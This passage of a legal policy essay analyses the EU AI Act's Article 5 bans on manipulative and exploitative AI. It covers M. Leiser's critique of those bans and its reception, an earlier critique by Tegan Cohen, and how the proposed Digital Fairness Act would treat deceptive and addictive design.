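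A regulator must still show a plausible link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The Commission says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say in which direction. This is a serious gap for the patterns that worry Leiser. Regulators could act on limited evidence if opacity counted against the company, but if it only made the link harder to establish, the most opaque systems would be the hardest to act against.

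Authorities should also ask whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The provider never intended this, but the ban applies if serious injury was reasonably likely and the provider took no suitable precautions.

### Lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, in which the methods are open, the information is accurate and people are free to decide. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. An app may also use subliminal techniques to teach a language if users know about them and freely agree.

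The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the stress of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Under Leiser's version of point (a), the same chatbot could be illegal, since it works subconsciously and the stress is arguably psychological harm.

The Commission treats compliance with other laws as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that such compliance can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act. This is hard to reconcile with Leiser's argument that those laws miss manipulation in the architecture. The Commission describes Article 25 of the Digital Services Act as a ban on dark patterns "within the user interface". A platform could comply with that article and still manipulate people through its algorithms,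 so a regulator examining the architecture should treat its compliance as weak evidence of lawful persuasion.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The authorities responsible for Article 5 have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case affects several countries, the national authority must inform the Commission, which can decide whether the system is prohibited. This power gives the Commission's interpretation weight even though it is non-binding and the Court of Justice could overrule it.

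The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of either ban, but it may affect how courts read them. Its new bans on sexual images make providers responsible for systems intended to produce such material, and also where that outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and they lack adequate safeguards. Legislators thus wrote a safeguards test into the new bans, whereas the Commission had to read one into Article 5(1)(a). A regulator could argue that the difference is deliberate and that precautions are no defence to manipulation. A company could reply that the Act's preamble already excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. The February 2025 guidelines do not settle the point because they predate the new bans and, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes, do not cover them.

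## How the article was received

Leiser's article has attracted little published discussion. Web searches found one substantial outside account, *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, and no detailed rebuttal. The piece appeared in The Regulatory Review, an online publication based at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. It probably dates from 2024, since it calls the AI Act "recently approved". It summarises Leiser's argument sympathetically and adds no criticism, so it shows interest in the article but is not an independent assessment.

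The piece presents the article as a call to redraft the Act. This is partly right, since much of what Leiser proposes would need legislation, but he introduces his recommendations as advice on "best interpreting" Article 5. The appeal to "the drafters" came late, because Parliament and the Council had already reached a provisional agreement in December 2023.

More seriously, the piece describes both bans in the 2021 wording, as Leiser's own checklist does. Readers would conclude that Article 5 covers neither voice-cloning fraud nor companies' exploitation of people in debt, although the enacted bans can cover both.

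The Regulatory Review states Leiser's complaint about vagueness more sharply than the rest of his argument, saying that a ban that might cover every kind of subconscious influence may not ban any particular kind. Leiser adds that medicine, psychology and law have no shared definition of subconscious influence or psychological harm. That would make expert evidence harder to use, but courts often give a term a legal meaning that other disciplines do not share, as they do with insanity in criminal law. His proposed wording, influence "at a subconscious level", is no more precise than the phrase it replaces.

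The summary also makes his proposals sound broader than they are. It describes him as asking for a rule against influencing users' values and decisions "by any nonobvious means". Taken literally, that rule would stop an online supermarket from putting its most profitable bread at the top of the page. Leiser's redrafted bans at least require some potential for harm.

Web searches turn up no independent work that builds on Leiser's analysis of Article 5, though they cover legal journals patchily and may miss some. The deceptive.design website lists the article, but Leiser wrote the entry himself, and it begins "New paper by me". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive and respond to dark patterns in language models, cites a different paper, which Leiser wrote with Santos on enforcement and hidden design. Citations of the two papers are easy to confuse because they cover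 similar ground. This one shows that the joint paper has reached researchers who study chatbots, but it doesn't imply a view on Article 5.

### An earlier critic of the same ban

Tegan Cohen, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, criticised the ban about a year before Leiser's article appeared. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cohen starts from much the same worry as Leiser, that millions of people deal every day with systems that learn their behavioural patterns and adapt to them. Cohen concludes that lawmakers need new frameworks for the kinds of manipulation machine learning makes possible. Leiser was more hopeful about the existing framework, provided that courts or legislators clarified it.

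Cohen and Leiser differ partly because they worked from different texts. Cohen's article came out in February 2023, before Parliament voted to widen the ban, while Leiser had a draft of the final agreement. Criticism of the 2021 proposal for covering too few techniques does not apply to the enacted law. The case for new frameworks is stronger, because the Act still requires a regulator to connect significant harm to a particular technique. Whatever the law calls the technique, that connection is hard to establish when a system treats every user differently.

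### What Leiser kept and what he changed

Leiser has since moved closer to Cohen's conclusion. In *Deceptive Design and Minors*, a report that appears among Dutch parliamentary papers, he still argues that the worst manipulation lies beneath the interface and that EU law does not deal with it adequately. But his main complaint about Article 5 is now that both bans set "very high thresholds for intervention", whereas the article focused on vague wording.

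This is a better diagnosis. Article 5(1)(b) should work best for children, because it names age. Suppose a game detects that a ten-year-old spends money after losing, and offers her a €4 upgrade each time she loses. The game exploits her age, and the offers may well change her behaviour, but a single purchase is not significant harm. A regulator would probably have to wait until the purchases added up or show that they were likely to. The Commission's guidelines help a little, since they count cumulative effects.

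The report is particularly concerned with "large action models", which predict what users want and act on the prediction without waiting for instructions. Leiser expects such models to combine personalised prompts, false urgency and small purchases, timed to a child's emotional state. Because the models keep adapting, he thinks regulators will struggle to audit them or to prove harm. The models would at least clearly meet the Act's definition of an AI system, whereas several examples in his article may not.

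His remedies have changed more than his diagnosis. The article tried to repair Article 5, whereas the report looks to a new law, the Digital Fairness Act, whose form was then unknown. Leiser recommends:

- design standards for children that prohibit countdown timers, loot boxes (random rewards that players pay for) and prompts to make purchases inside an app;
- regular audits of platforms' algorithms;
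- a ban on dynamic pricing, personalised urgency cues and nudges that exploit cognitive biases, particularly where children are concerned;
- tools that help regulators to detect manipulation in the system architecture.

Audits address the problem of proof more directly than redefining "subliminal" could, because an auditor can look for a manipulative technique before anyone is harmed. But platforms would carry out many audits themselves, and they would have little reason to look hard. The proposed ban on nudges would also need careful drafting, because a reminder to take a break from a game may exploit a cognitive bias too.

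The report warns that consumer law may fail children in digital spaces where it does not treat them as consumers. Article 5 has an advantage here because it protects people whether or not they have bought or signed up for anything. A pupil may not be the customer of learning software that her school chose, but the software could still distort her behaviour.

Leiser's book *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design and the Law* (2025) extends the argument to other countries, including the United States, Brazil and India. One of its three parts is called "Manipulation Beneath the Interface", so the distinction between interface and architecture remains central. Leiser had suggested in the article that the AI Act could be a "bastion" against covert tactics, whereas the publisher's description of the book lists the Act among laws that "fail to address deceptive design practices". The change fits the report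 on minors, but the description is marketing copy without an explanation of which part of Article 5 fails, or why.

The book carries endorsements from academics and from current and former regulators, including Helen Dixon, Ireland's former data protection commissioner, and Dries Cuijpers of the Dutch consumer authority. Santos, Leiser's co-author, also endorsed it. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are not reviews. None of them mentions Article 5.

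### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the text may change considerably. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty obligations for digital services. Companies would have twelve months to comply after it entered into force.

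The proposal came out of the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law. Leiser mentions that he contributed to policy work in the Commission team responsible for the existing directive, but there is no documented link between his reading of Article 5 and the proposal.

The new ban on deceptive design, in Article 10, fixes only some of the faults that Leiser finds in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. It would bind every trader with an online interface, not just platforms, including an airline that sells tickets on its own website. It would also apply to practices that the Digital Services Act leaves to consumer and data protection law. But its wording is close to Article 25's, and it again concerns "online interfaces", so Leiser's objection still applies unless courts read that term broadly.

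Other parts of the proposal cover more of the architecture. The proposal carries over the directive's general ban on unfair commercial practices, which applies wherever a company hides the deception. A regulator could use the ban in a case like Google's location tracking without having to show that the software was AI or that anyone suffered significant harm. But this is largely existing law. Domínguez de Olazábal argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that complex assessments of unfairness have not stopped such practices from spreading. She advises European Digital Rights, a group that campaigned for stricter rules.

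The proposal would blacklist ten deceptive designs, and the Commission could later extend the list without a full legislative procedure. The list includes deliberately complicated ways of refusing something. Leiser's slowed opt-out might qualify, in which case a regulator would not have to prove harm. In their overview, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, including Santos (2026), note that Article 29 would also ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Because "any conduct" is wider than interface design, the ban could cover a system that delays or quietly reverses a user's attempt to switch a feature off.

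The rules on profiling directly address Leiser's concern with hidden personalisation, but they are narrow. Article 12 would prohibit adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. It might therefore make it illegal to target adverts at people with dyslexia, but probably not at people who give in to time pressure. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it, as noted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

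Article 13 restricts personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, again only if the trader knows whom it is dealing with. Neither article requires traders to collect extra data to find out. This is consistent with data protection, but it leaves a gap for software that learns by trial and error, which may detect that a customer accepts higher prices late at night without anyone at the company knowing that she is ill or desperate.

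Consumer law protects people with a wider range of weaknesses than Article 5 of the AI Act does. The proposal, like the existing directive, covers "credulity", which is close to the suggestibility that Leiser wanted the AI Act to cover. The proposal also covers misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries also change how people respond to commercial pressure. Ordinary tiredness would hardly be grave enough for the proposal to cover, although a system that tracks behaviour could easily detect and use it.

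The proposal also covers influence that builds up over time, the case that Article 5 handles worst. It treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a regulator would not need to find a purchase or contract that the manipulation caused. The impact assessment includes lost time in its estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

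Article 17 of the proposal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among people who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. That figure is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action or did not respond.

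An off switch is a reasonable remedy for autoplay, which users can see and may find annoying. It is much less effective against a recommendation system that has gradually changed what someone wants to watch, because that person may see no reason to use the switch.
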